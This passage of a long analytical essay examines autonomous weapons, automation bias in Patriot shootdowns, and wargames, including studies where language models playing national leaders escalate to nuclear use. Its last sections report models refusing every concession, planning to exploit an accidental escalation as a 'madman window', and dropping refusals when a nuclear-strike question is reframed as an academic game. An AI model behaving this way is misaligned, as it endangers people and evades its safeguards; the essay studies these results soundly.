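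Militaries also automate for reasons other than speed. NDTV reports that the race in Ukraine centres on keeping weapons working under heavy electronic jamming. A drone that can follow its target without a radio link is useful even if its operator has plenty of time to decide. Ukraine is also short of soldiers. Its former top commander Valerii Zaluzhnyi has said that it must win the race for autonomy by 2027, according to Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*. An agreement to slow down decisions would not address jamming or the shortage of soldiers.

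### Testing, older defences and cheap losses

One reply to Altmann and Sauer is that armed forces have strong reasons to keep control of their own weapons. A swarm that starts an unwanted battle or shoots at friendly aircraft is a bad weapon, and officers who have spent their careers on safety procedures will test any swarm before they use it. Altmann and Sauer concede that militaries have a motive to keep people involved, because automated weapons might rapidly destroy their own side's forces.

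The American Patriot batteries in Iraq show how an army can lose control of an automated weapon despite taking precautions. After one shot down a British Tornado in 2003, the US Army kept the batteries on standby to prevent automatic launches. A battery then falsely detected a ballistic missile, probably because of electromagnetic interference. Its operator brought it to "ready" to prepare for an engagement. But the battery was in automatic-fire mode, which the operator either didn't know or had forgotten, so it launched immediately. The missile hit an American F-18, and Army investigators have not been able to explain why.

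Testing is also hardest where it matters most to Altmann and Sauer's argument. UNIDIR noted in 2016 that Google's self-driving cars had covered more than two million kilometres on real roads, and that the company still wanted considerably more testing. Navies can't practise a crisis with a rival's secret software even once, but they can test limits that don't depend on what the rival does. If the prime minister's engineers program the swarm to stop after two shots until a person allows more, they can check that rule against any simulated enemy.

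Another reply is that automatic defences against missiles and shells have operated for decades without starting a war. This is good evidence about those weapons, most of which shoot at incoming objects close to the ship or base they protect. Destroying a missile doesn't give the attacker's software a new attack to respond to, so the exchange doesn't spiral. A defence that also fires at whoever launched the missile could start a spiral, as could a swarm that patrols near the other side's swarm. Altmann and Sauer expect no spiral when only one side has autonomous weapons, so decades of use against opponents without them don't test the argument.

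The number of chances for error also matters. Patriot batteries fired in only 11 engagements during the invasion of Iraq, and two of those hit friendly aircraft. But 60 batteries were operating while coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, which gave the batteries millions of chances to make a mistake, so their error rate per chance was tiny. Thousands of cheap drones on each side of a strait could produce a similar number of chances in peacetime, and a single error could start an exchange of fire.

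The strongest reply is that a government can absorb the loss of a drone more easily than the death of a crew. It can wait, investigate and complain without having to explain to grieving families why it did not retaliate. Drones also have no crew to protect, so programmers can make them hold fire in situations where a frightened sailor might shoot. Researchers have tested the first idea with human participants in experiments on drone losses and in a RAND wargame.

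But losing a drone kills no crew, which also makes it easier to take risks. Altmann and Sauer argue that leaders will send uncrewed forces to places where they would hesitate to send crews, so the two sides' forces will meet more often. If the chance that an encounter ends in war falls by half but there are three times as many encounters, the overall risk rises by half. Altmann and Sauer also think that swarms would reward a surprise attack, since they would be cheap and hard to stop. The drones may also be near something vital to a government, such as a nuclear submarine or a command post.

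### Autonomous drones in Ukraine

McAuliffe (2026), in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, reports that Russia and Ukraine both use drones with AI that navigates, recognises targets and steers towards them. She thinks a battlefield with hundreds or thousands of fully autonomous drones is plausible within a few years but does not exist yet. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* also finds that the autonomy in use is partial and that human oversight remains critical to engagement decisions.

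There is now evidence of drones that choose their final target. On 6 July 2026, a small Russian fixed-wing drone flew towards a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, hit a wall and killed three civilians. Ukrainian investigators examined the wreckage from this and several other attacks and believe they can prove that Russia lets AI make the final choice, according to Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), a Norwegian report based on the New York Times. *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) says the investigators recovered an Nvidia computer module and unencrypted object-recognition software. *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that experts think these were the first deaths Russia has caused without a human in the loop.

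The evidence comes from one side in a war, but wreckage with readable code is better evidence than a manufacturer's advertisement. Ukraine may have done the same earlier, though that claim rests on a developer's word. According to Шподарева (2026), in *Без оператора і без зв’язку*, the Ukrainian drone developer told New Scientist that AI drones had found and hit people by themselves in a trial about two years before.

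People still decide to launch these drones and presumably choose where to send them, so only the choice of target within an area is automated. Automating that choice is enough to make a drone autonomous under the Pentagon's definition.

Public reporting has not linked these engagements to any escalation between states. This is mildly reassuring about autonomous attacks in an existing war, but it barely tests Altmann and Sauer's mechanism. Russia and Ukraine were already fighting, so a mistaken strike could not start a war between them. The drone in Zaporizhzhia was also attacking a city, where no automated force was programmed to strike back at Russia. People decided how Ukraine would respond, and they had time to examine the wreckage.

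Tsvok expects Ukraine's separate AI systems to merge before long into one network that monitors the whole front. *Ukraine's defence AI chief predicts new paradigm of warfare* (Cyprus Mail, 2026) reports that he told Reuters the two countries would be fighting a "war of operating systems" within three to five years. If such networks can order attacks without approval, each side's software will be responding to the other's. The war may then provide a closer test of how automated forces interact, but it could show only whether they make existing fighting worse. Whether they can turn a crisis into a war depends on what happens when two of them meet in a place like the strait before anyone has fired.

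## When the human is present but defers to the machine

When a frigate's missile system is set to "ask", no missile leaves the ship until somebody presses a button. This is formal control, and a navy can guarantee it in software. Effective judgment also requires that the person at the button could refuse, and sometimes would, so an officer who approves every shot the console proposes is not exercising it.

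John Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, began working on the Patriot air-defence system in the late 1970s. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he writes that such systems must stay under "positive human control", a requirement nobody has clearly defined. In his experience, officials accepted little more than a "warm body" at the console as meeting it. He thinks an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated.

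To have a real chance of refusing a bad shot, the frigate's officer needs time, in the 160 seconds before the aircraft arrives, to look at something other than the proposal. The officer also needs independent information, such as an airline timetable or a radio call, because a console that displays only the system's conclusion gives no means of finding a mistake in it. The officer must know how airliners move on radar and how the system tends to go wrong, and must have the authority to say no without first reaching a superior. Refusing must also carry no penalty, because an officer who expects blame for every missed attacker, but none for approving a mistake, will learn to approve.

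Some current systems save time by reducing the number of people involved. Using an AI-assisted system called Maven, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq with 20 support staff, where the earlier cell needed more than 2,000 (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026, *What is Human in Judgment*). A commander can still decide on every target, but far fewer people are there to notice a wrong target.

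### Errors of omission and commission

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output over other evidence or one's own judgment. It leads to two kinds of error. In an error of omission, a person misses something because the machine did not flag it. On the frigate, the crew might overlook an attacker on the radar because the console beside it gave no alert. In an error of commission, a person follows the machine against better evidence, as when the officer approves a shot at an aircraft that the radar shows climbing away.

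The psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured both errors in an experiment published in 1999. It was the first direct comparison of cockpit tasks with and without a computer's help, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000). Eighty students flew simulated flights, using a joystick to follow a moving target while they watched gauges and a map. They had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a waypoint. Half also had a computer aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The experimenters told this group that the gauges and map were always right but the aid was not. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six.

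In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka writes that students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41 per cent), while students without it missed 0.18 of the same six (3 per cent). Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (65 per cent), although the gauges or the map contradicted every one. Only one student followed none of them, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

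The aid still raised the students' average score from about 84 correct responses to 89. With it, they got about 11 more right among the 88 events on which it worked properly, but about 6 fewer among the 12 on which it failed. The aid was therefore worth having unless a mistake it caused did more than about 1.8 times as much damage as one it prevented. On the frigate, an aid could cause a mistake that destroyed an airliner or prevent one that lost the ship.

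On average, the students guessed that the aid's instructions were right 82 per cent of the time, when the true figure was 94 per cent, so a belief that it was infallible does not explain why they followed it. Students who noticed more wrong instructions made fewer errors, and those who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and waypoints made more.

Pilots have made the same kind of error as students at a simulator, who have little at stake. Aviation Today reports that in simulated flights, the cockpit display showed a message warning of an engine fire that was not happening. Researchers had reminded the pilots beforehand that five other indicators could confirm a fire. Nearly all of the pilots shut down the engine, then said on a questionnaire that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

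### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Early on 23 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. An American Patriot battery nearby was watching for ballistic missiles. Its computer classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, and the crew's screen showed one coming straight at them. The crew fired, killing the Tornado's pilot and navigator.

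The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) describes how little other information the battery's crew had. The computer's criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq was known to have. The aircraft did not answer the battery's identification signal, probably because of a power failure that the aircrew could not see. The battery had never loaded the codes for a second, simpler signal that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it reached headquarters through another battery's radio and had no wider picture of the air traffic.

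The Ministry of Defence says the crew had about a minute to decide. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, says they had less than ten seconds. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. But the Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and British investigators listed that training among the causes. US Central Command concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The crew had the authority to hold fire, but they had almost no independent information, little practice with false alarms, and reason to think that waiting might kill them.

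On 2 April, a Patriot missile hit the American F-18 and killed its pilot after an order to bring launchers from standby to "ready" unexpectedly set off an automatic launch. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley writes that an officer at battalion headquarters gave the order. In his account, the missile they were targeting did not exist, and when the Patriot missile neared its supposed position and switched on its own seeker, it found the F-18 instead. According to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, the official inquiry reached a somewhat different conclusion, that two batteries had mistaken the jet itself for an Iraqi missile and that soldiers had violated launch procedures.

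According to Hawley, the officer at headquarters made the decision to fire without knowing it. This differs from trusting a machine too much, and being more sceptical of the computer would not necessarily have prevented it. An Army board recommended a reprimand because the officer had not aborted the missile in flight. Hawley thought the board was judging in hindsight. Ricks (2004) reported in *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* that the pilot's father, a former combat pilot, did not want anyone punished either.

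The inquiries also criticised the Army's preparation for the war. The Army board called Patriot "too lethal" for crews "trained to such a limited standard". An Army briefing in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) found that operators had become less skilled at keeping track of aircraft because they had concentrated on ballistic missiles for twelve years. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, judged that a largely automatic procedure and operators trained to trust the software would suit a heavy missile attack. But in Iraq, coalition flights outnumbered the enemy missiles that Patriot engaged by more than 4,000 to one, so a system that mistook 1 flight in 4,500 for a missile would report about as many false missiles as real ones.

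Hawley has a stake in this account, since he had warned the Army in 1992 about relying on Patriot's automatic mode. But the official investigations support his main point, that the crews did what the Army had taught them to do. "Automation bias" may therefore be a misleading term for the cause of the Tornado shootdown, if it suggests a quirk in the operators' minds. To prevent similar errors, an army that orders its crews to trust a computer has to change that order as well as the crews.

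### Who gives way to the machine

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested whether knowing about AI changes how readily people defer to it. They studied 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Respondents had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft in a picture belonged to their own military or an enemy's. In most rounds, they then received advice from an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the advice was right.

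Horowitz and Kahn expected people who knew nothing about AI to distrust it, people who knew a little to trust it too much, and people who knew a lot to trust it about the right amount. The chance of changing an answer after AI advice was 20 per cent for those with the least AI background, peaked at 25 per cent for those with somewhat more, and fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. Random advice would contradict about half of first answers. If almost nobody changed an answer that the AI agreed with, the 25 per cent group changed their answers about half the time when it disagreed.

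These figures measure how often people changed their answers, not how often they were wrong to do so. The respondents with the most AI background changed their answers least, so the switching rate alone cannot show that they were well calibrated and that the least experienced were averse to AI. A separate result on accuracy is better evidence for this. Among respondents who had done badly in practice rounds, those with more AI background made better use of the AI's advice, and their accuracy rose from about 50 to nearly 70 per cent.

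Kahn and two colleagues ran the same experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were of similar age and had attended university. In the easier rounds, respondents could check the aircraft against a guide. Cadets changed their answer to match wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of these rounds, and the public in 9.0 per cent. Counting only the rounds in which the advice was wrong, and adjusting for differences such as sex, AI background and practice scores, the figures were 8.3 and 18.2 per cent.

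The cadets were also better at the task, with 77 per cent correct in practice against 52 per cent for the public. This complicates the comparison, because people who recognise the aircraft have less reason to defer to the adviser, but only people whose first answer is right can be misled into a wrong one. The cadets also paid more attention to what they were told about the adviser. They changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of rounds when told it had been tested extensively and in 4.6 per cent when told testing was still under way. The public changed their answers at nearly the same rate in both cases.

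Kahn and colleagues call this the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. They suggest that West Point's training helped, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. The public had answered in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. Fewer than half of the cadets who received the invitation completed the survey, and those who did were not under fire. The experiment also could not measure errors of omission, because respondents who received no advice had no chance to revise their answers.

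### Distrust of a machine that is right

People can also reject a machine's advice when it is correct, which researchers call algorithm aversion. Patriot's record in Iraq shows how dangerous this could be. Nine of its 11 engagements were against real missiles, and none of those missiles caused damage. A crew that had refused every proposed shot would have spared both aircraft but let all nine missiles through. Although Hawley criticizes the automatic mode, he thinks a large missile attack could overwhelm operators who control the system too tightly.

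If the frigate's system is set to "ask" and proposes a justified shot, an officer who distrusts it will hold fire. The ship may be lost as a result, but holding fire does not start a fight. Distrust is more likely to cause unwanted escalation when the machine has correctly marked an aircraft as harmless and the crew shoots anyway. Kahn and colleagues put the Vincennes in this category, but a crew under stress can misread its screens without distrusting the computer.

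The West Point experiment provides little evidence on this point. Kahn and colleagues classed 44.4 per cent of the cadets' responses and 45.1 per cent of the public's as aversion, but the count seems to include people who had nothing to change because their first answer was already right. They acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer.

### A check that always agrees

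The argument for a human fail-safe depends on people and machines failing in different ways, but a person whose only evidence is the machine's conclusion will be wrong whenever the machine is. An officer who always agrees with the machine therefore provides no restraint beyond the second or two it takes to press the button. Even an officer who rejects 1 false alarm in 10 barely reduces the risk of a mistaken launch, as in the island example.

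An officer who defers to the machine can also give everyone else false confidence. Tests before the war had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft. According to Hawley, the people responsible for the system assumed that operators would make up for this, and never tested whether they could. Without an operator to rely on, somebody might have insisted on fixing the software.

Making the machine more accurate does not necessarily solve the problem. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more automation-bias errors with an aid that is always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. Suppose engineers cut the false alarms in the island example by four-fifths, but the officer comes to trust the system more and rejects only 1 false alarm in 10 instead of 19 in 20. Mistaken launches would more than triple.

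Even a deferential officer adds no shots that the system wouldn't have taken alone, and can still switch the system off after its first mistake, so deference is not an argument for the "fire" setting. But it does undermine the claim that putting a person at the console is enough to make a ship safe in a crisis.

### Training and design

If training taught the Patriot crews to trust the system, different training might teach them to question it. Skitka's group tested this idea with 144 students on the same flight simulator, some alone and some in pairs. Students given ordinary instructions followed 3.84 of six wrong directives on average. Those told they must verify every directive followed 3.31, a difference that could be due to chance. Those who were also taught about automation bias and how to guard against it followed 2.59, about a third fewer than with ordinary instructions, but the lesson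 did not reduce errors of omission.

Adding the word "Verify" to each directive on the screen had no effect, and neither did adding a second crew member. That person, also a student, had multiplication problems to do and could not press the buttons, so the experiment did not test a rule requiring two officers to approve each shot.

Accountability might help, but perhaps only if people feel it. In a study of professional pilots by Mosier, Skitka and Heers, making them accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable anyway checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful to begin with.

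Kahn and colleagues cite research finding that the best design methods make users check the machine's answer independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust. A navy could, for example, require the officer to classify each track from the raw radar picture before the console displays its own classification. Respondents in both aircraft-identification experiments answered before seeing the machine's advice, but neither experiment compared this order with showing the advice first. Classifying first would also take up some of the time the officer needs to decide.

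The Army's attempt to retrain its Patriot crews is the most realistic test so far, and the results are discouraging. After 2003, the Army added more oversight of decisions to fire, accepted that the system could be wrong, and began teaching crews how to question its classifications. Yet in a 2006 test of upgraded software, crews again shot at friendly aircraft too often, and in 2017 Hawley reported that such errors still occurred when tests departed from the script. He does not conclude that training is useless. The crews in the 2006 test had not met their training goals, and the Army still moved soldiers to other jobs before they became proficient. Patriot's developers had expected automation to reduce the need for training, but Hawley thinks it increased that need.

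## Experiments on restraint by humans and machines

The argument for keeping a person in the loop depends on the assumption that people tend to hold back when they are unsure. History is a poor test of this because no crisis has been repeated with a machine deciding instead of a person. Researchers therefore use wargames, in which players make the decisions in an invented conflict. The researchers can run the same crisis several times, changing one detail to see whether the decisions change.

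### Officials facing a rival's AI

For *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), RAND ran a wargame in which players could choose how much autonomy to give their autonomous systems. The players used these settings to show resolve, much as the frigate's captain might switch to "fire" to warn the neighbour. The speed of the systems then led to escalation that RAND classed as inadvertent, roughly the outcome Altmann and Sauer feared from two swarms.

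RAND called the work exploratory, and a single game can show only that such an outcome is plausible. Without a parallel game in which people approved every shot, nobody can tell whether slower systems would have avoided it. RAND also expected future machines to be worse than people at understanding signals, especially a rival's attempts to de-escalate, but the game did not measure this.

CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes a more controlled experiment from early 2023. Its 29 players, all with at least ten years' experience in national security, made decisions for Green State, a nuclear power whose ally was in a maritime dispute with another nuclear power, Purple State. The researchers randomly divided the players into two groups and gave both the same briefing, except that they told only one group how far Purple had built AI into its military and government. Purple followed a script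 that became more violent over three rounds. It began with a standoff, then fired missiles at the ally's bases, and finally attacked Green's own satellites, radars and ports with conventional weapons.

In the first round, each player picked three responses from a menu of 24, each graded from 1 to 6 for escalation. The overall level of escalation did not differ significantly between the groups, and neither did the players' later estimates of nuclear risk. The groups differed most clearly in the third round, when players who did not know how Purple used AI chose stronger conventional attacks, though still no nuclear ones, and argued for "escalating to de-escalate".

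CSIS concludes that AI is as likely to stabilise a crisis as to destabilise it, but 29 players are too few to establish this. Even if the true rates of choosing a military response were 30 per cent in one group and 60 per cent in the other, a statistical test with about 15 players in each group would miss the difference more often than not. The one significant result could also be due to chance. CSIS made at least six comparisons, and six independent comparisons between identical groups would produce at least one significant difference about a quarter of the time.

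Every player faced a rival with some AI, and people made all of Green's decisions, so the game tested how people react to uncertainty about a rival's machines. In their discussions, players in both groups looked for ways to slow the crisis and talk to Purple's leaders, which fits the premise that people hold back. But their briefing had also told them to limit the risk of a wider war.

### Losing a drone or losing a crew

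In *Wargame of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg (2022) tested whether losing a drone provokes less retaliation than losing a crew. He divided 28 people with military experience into seven teams. Each team acted as an American planning staff during a territorial dispute between an invented ally, Dakastan, and its neighbour Katunia. A Katunian missile had shot down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft over Dakastan, and the team had 30 minutes to recommend a response. For four teams the aircraft was a Predator drone, and for the other three it was an MC-12 with four people aboard, all of whom had died.

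All three MC-12 teams recommended military strikes, but none of the drone teams did. The drone teams preferred measures such as condemning Katunia at the United Nations, moving flights away from the border or escorting them with fighters. Two MC-12 teams, but no drone teams, talked about punishing Katunia.

Seven teams is a small sample, but such a clean split is unlikely to be luck. If the type of aircraft had made no difference and three teams were going to recommend strikes anyway, random assignment would have put all three in the MC-12 group 1 time in 35.

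Real incidents show a similar pattern. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone, and Russia took no visible action. The next month Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. When Iran destroyed an American drone in 2019, President Trump ordered a strike but cancelled it less than an hour before it was due, according to an essay on The Forge, an Australian defence website. The United States carried out a cyber attack instead. Trump had time to change his mind, and he had mentioned the absence of a pilot on the drone as a reason for restraint.

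The essay nevertheless argues, as Altmann and Sauer do, that leaders take more risks with drones. In February 2018 an armed Iranian drone flew into Israel from Syria. Israel shot it down and bombed the base it had come from. Syrian missiles brought down an Israeli F-16, and Israel then struck targets near Damascus. Lin-Greenberg's game could not have captured this risk-taking, because it covered only the response of the side that lost the aircraft. Boston University's *The Remote Revolution* reports that he now thinks drones lead to more frequent but generally less intense confrontations.

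People decided how to respond in all seven of Lin-Greenberg's games, so the results support removing crews from aircraft, which a navy can do while still leaving decisions to fire to people. The results also show that human restraint is conditional, since officers with nothing at stake recommended bombing a fictional country over the deaths of four fictional people.

### Language models as national leaders

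Other researchers have replaced the players with large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Rivera and colleagues (2024) found that several models tended to escalate in simplified conflicts. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared models with 107 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and very sensitive to how the scenario was framed, according to Payne's summary in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). The study is a rare comparison of people and models in the same crisis, but the models it tested are now several generations old.

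Kenneth Payne, of King's College London, ran longer games with newer models. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games.

Each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then chose a public signal of its intentions and a private action, which did not have to match the signal. The actions came from a list of 30 that ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and both sides chose at the same time. The side with the more escalatory action generally gained territory, in proportion to the gap between the two actions. A side won outright once its lead reached 5 points.

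At least one side raised its nuclear alert or sent some other nuclear signal in every game. By Payne's count, tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, were involved in 20 of the 21 games (95 per cent). Threats of strategic nuclear attack occurred in 76 per cent.

| Model | Games in which it reached tactical nuclear use | Games in which it reached strategic threats | Games in which it reached all-out nuclear war |
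|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The figures for tactical use may be somewhat too high, because Payne appears to count every action from a certain rung upwards. That would include threats of a strategic attack, which rank above tactical use even though no weapon is fired. The figures for all-out war also include unintended escalation. Gemini chose all-out war once, but GPT-5.2 reached it twice only because the simulation randomly made some nuclear-level actions more extreme than the player had intended.

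Eight of the 30 options were concessions, from a minimal one to complete surrender, and no model chose any of them. Models sometimes reduced the violence, but after one side took a nuclear-level action, the other de-escalated only 25 per cent of the time.

Twelve games had a deadline and nine did not, and GPT-5.2 escalated much further when there was one. It typically went no further than a show of nuclear force in games without a deadline, but beyond threatening a strategic attack in games with one. Against the other models, it lost all four of its open-ended games and won six of the eight with deadlines. In one of those wins, Claude was well ahead on the second-last turn and took GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic attack and won.

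A government that had tested GPT-5.2 only in crises without deadlines might have judged it safe. However, Payne's scenarios with deadlines also differed in other ways from those without, and those differences may have caused part of the change in the model's behavior.

The models also handled accidents badly. When the simulation made an action more extreme than intended, it told only the side that had taken the action. Schelling wanted a government in that position to show quickly that it had not meant to attack. In several of Payne's examples, the models instead planned to take advantage of the other side mistaking the accident for a deliberate act. GPT-5.2 wrote that one of its accidents had opened a "'madman' window", because the opponent might now believe it was willing to escalate unpredictably.

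### A crisis that stayed calm until the goal changed

League and Dawson, two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, expected escalation in their own game because of the results from Payne and from Rivera and colleagues. Their paper, *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026), describes three versions of a crisis between Red and Blue, two nuclear-armed countries with an old border dispute. AI players wrote their own moves instead of choosing from a menu.

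In the first version, the players also set their own aims. They carried out some nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. In the second, League and Dawson gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, which shifted the balance slightly in its favour. The players again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. In the third, Red had the explicit objective of settling the dispute on its own terms, and the crisis turned into a nuclear war.

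League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and they do not name the model. Even a model that used nuclear weapons in half of its games would have a 1 in 8 chance of using none in three games. But the change they report between the second and third versions was to Red's instructions, so Red's goal is the most likely cause of the different results.

The reason League and Dawson's first two versions were so much calmer than Payne's games is less clear. Their players, unlike Payne's, had no assigned goals and no menu, and League and Dawson do not know which difference mattered. They propose running one scenario a few hundred times with one fixed version of a model, varying the goal and the menu separately. That experiment would be inexpensive, and it should come before anyone treats the 95 per cent figure as a property of language models in general.

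### Goals, deadlines and training text

Payne's scoring gives a model good reason to escalate, because a player usually gains ground by choosing a more violent action than its opponent and usually loses ground by conceding. Claude described a lead of 3.98 points as "close to total victory", so the models were evidently tracking the score.

The rules also made nuclear attack less dangerous to the attacker than it would be in reality. Under the victory conditions Payne lists, a game ends in mutual destruction only if both sides choose all-out nuclear war on the same turn. Two of the deadline games ended in knockout nuclear strikes on the last turn, leaving the other side no turn in which to retaliate. In the island example, much of the loss of 80 from striking first comes from what the neighbour can still do afterwards. If everything ended before the neighbour could respond, a prime minister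 who expected to lose the island would have little reason not to launch. Real leaders have to face what happens after a strike, and Schelling's argument for secure retaliatory forces depends on this.

Different models also behaved differently under the same rules. In a scenario about defending an ally, a game between Claude and Gemini reached threats of strategic attack and ended within 16 turns. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played the same scenario for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signals, even though one slowly lost territory throughout. Escalation therefore seems to depend on both the model and the goal, and testing one model cannot show that another will be restrained.

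In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) look for the cause in the models' training data. The best-known works on nuclear strategy, including Schelling's, deal with threats and resolve. Strategists have written much less about ending a nuclear war early or tolerating defeat. Governments also publicly exaggerate how ready they are to use nuclear weapons, since deterrence depends on it, while officials express their doubts in private, so models cannot learn from them.

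The players in the CSIS game expected that a program trained on past crises would seldom predict war, because wars are rare. That may be true of a program trained on a record of events that includes quiet years. But a language model learns from what people chose to write down, and strategists write far more about crises than about quiet years.

Training text cannot be the whole explanation either, because GPT-5.2 had learned from the same text when it held back in open-ended games as when it threatened strategic attack before a deadline. The text may matter more for what a model does once it has a reason to escalate. It could help explain why no model in Payne's games offered even a small concession.

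Payne suspects that GPT-5.2 was restrained in open-ended games because of another stage of training, in which people rate a model's answers and developers reward the ones that seem helpful and harmless. This may teach the model to avoid aggression. If so, the training made GPT-5.2 slower to escalate but set no firm limit. GPT-5.2 never chose all-out war itself. In one game with a deadline, it described its nuclear strikes as strictly limited to military targets, shortly before the simulation turned them into an all-out attack. Payne acknowledges that an outsider cannot prove where the restraint came from.

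Small changes in a prompt can also remove a model's restraint. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) tested nine models on whether a nuclear-armed country should launch its weapons in the last round of a contest with a country that has none. Launching wins the game, and retaliation is impossible. When the researchers asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, several models, particularly Claude Sonnet, refused to answer. When they presented the same decision as a move in an academic game, all nine took part. This kind of refusal is therefore a much weaker safeguard than a lock that needs a code.

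Models may sometimes repeat history instead of reasoning about the crisis they are given. In a set of Napoleonic wargames that League and Dawson ran, France invaded Russia in 1812 whatever else had happened in the game. Payne considered whether his models were just copying the Cold War, and argued that if they were, they would not have used nuclear weapons, since neither superpower used them during it. But the models could still have been copying Cold War strategists, who wrote many scenarios in which the superpowers did use them.

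The models' explanations do not settle these questions. Payne made each model write its reasoning before choosing an action, so the reasoning was not an excuse invented afterwards. But a model can write a sensible analysis and then act on something else. In open-ended games, GPT-5.2 often explained accurately how its opponent was exploiting its restraint, yet remained restrained.

### Whether players in games are a fair baseline

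Payne calls the rate of nuclear use in his games remarkably high by historical standards. Any use would look high by that measure, because no government has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Those governments were not playing a game, so a better comparison would be with people who played under Payne's rules, but he had no human players. Experienced officials might also escalate if doing so gained them territory and the game ended on turn 12.

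The CSIS players stayed below the nuclear threshold, even after Purple attacked their own country. Comparing this result with Payne's 95 per cent does not show that people are more restrained than models, because CSIS told its players to limit the risk of a wider war, and they could not win by escalating further than Purple. Lamparth and colleagues' comparison is more useful because the experts and the models faced the same scenario.

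Even that comparison depends on how games affect people's behaviour. Lin-Greenberg accepts that low stakes and a compressed timetable may lead players to take risks they would avoid in a real crisis. League and Dawson think games give players a strong bias towards action. Citing anecdotal evidence, Panda and Reddie add that people in wargames overstate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, as governments do in public.

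If the game made the experts in Lamparth and colleagues' study more aggressive, real leaders would be more cautious than those experts, and the difference between people and models would be larger than it appears. But the game may have made the models more aggressive too. Several models would discuss a nuclear launch only when researchers called it a game, and nobody knows how they would behave if they had reason to think the crisis was real.

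Real stakes could also improve or worsen people's judgment. Payne thinks that intense fear helped to restrain Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962, but fear also seems to have contributed to the Vincennes crew's mistakes. A seminar game removes that fear, so it may hide both effects. A language model has nothing to lose in a game or a war, so the difference between them can affect it only through the information it receives.

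Results also depend on who plays. Lin-Greenberg's teams had military experience, and he notes that elected leaders might give more weight to public opinion. CSIS would have liked more players from outside the United States. Researchers can run a model thousands of times at little cost, but League and Dawson compare this to weighing a steak a hundred times with the butcher's thumb on the scale, because every copy has the same biases and repetition makes the estimate more precise without making it more accurate.

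### Replacing the person or advising them

These experiments have little bearing on the frigate's missile system, which follows fixed criteria and does not reason about its reputation. Language models are more likely to do the work of a prime minister's advisers. Payne writes that nobody proposes letting the models make nuclear decisions, but he expects AI to become more involved in choosing targets, assessing escalation and communicating in a crisis.

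For that work, the evidence is a good reason not to give a model the final decision. Changing a deadline or objective seems able to make a calm model aggressive, and a government cannot test every combination before a crisis. People respond to deadlines and objectives too, and Lin-Greenberg's MC-12 teams did not always choose restraint. But people vary in how they respond. If 1 captain in 10 would fire in some ambiguous situation, and 40 ships meet it in the same week, about four will fire. If all 40 ships rely on one model, none may fire, or nearly all may.

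The studies do not show that a person is always the safer choice. A navy that replaced an angry planning staff with software that never retaliated would have made some crises less dangerous, but it would also have been easier to attack. GPT-5.2 came close to never retaliating in Payne's open-ended games, and its opponents took advantage of this every time.

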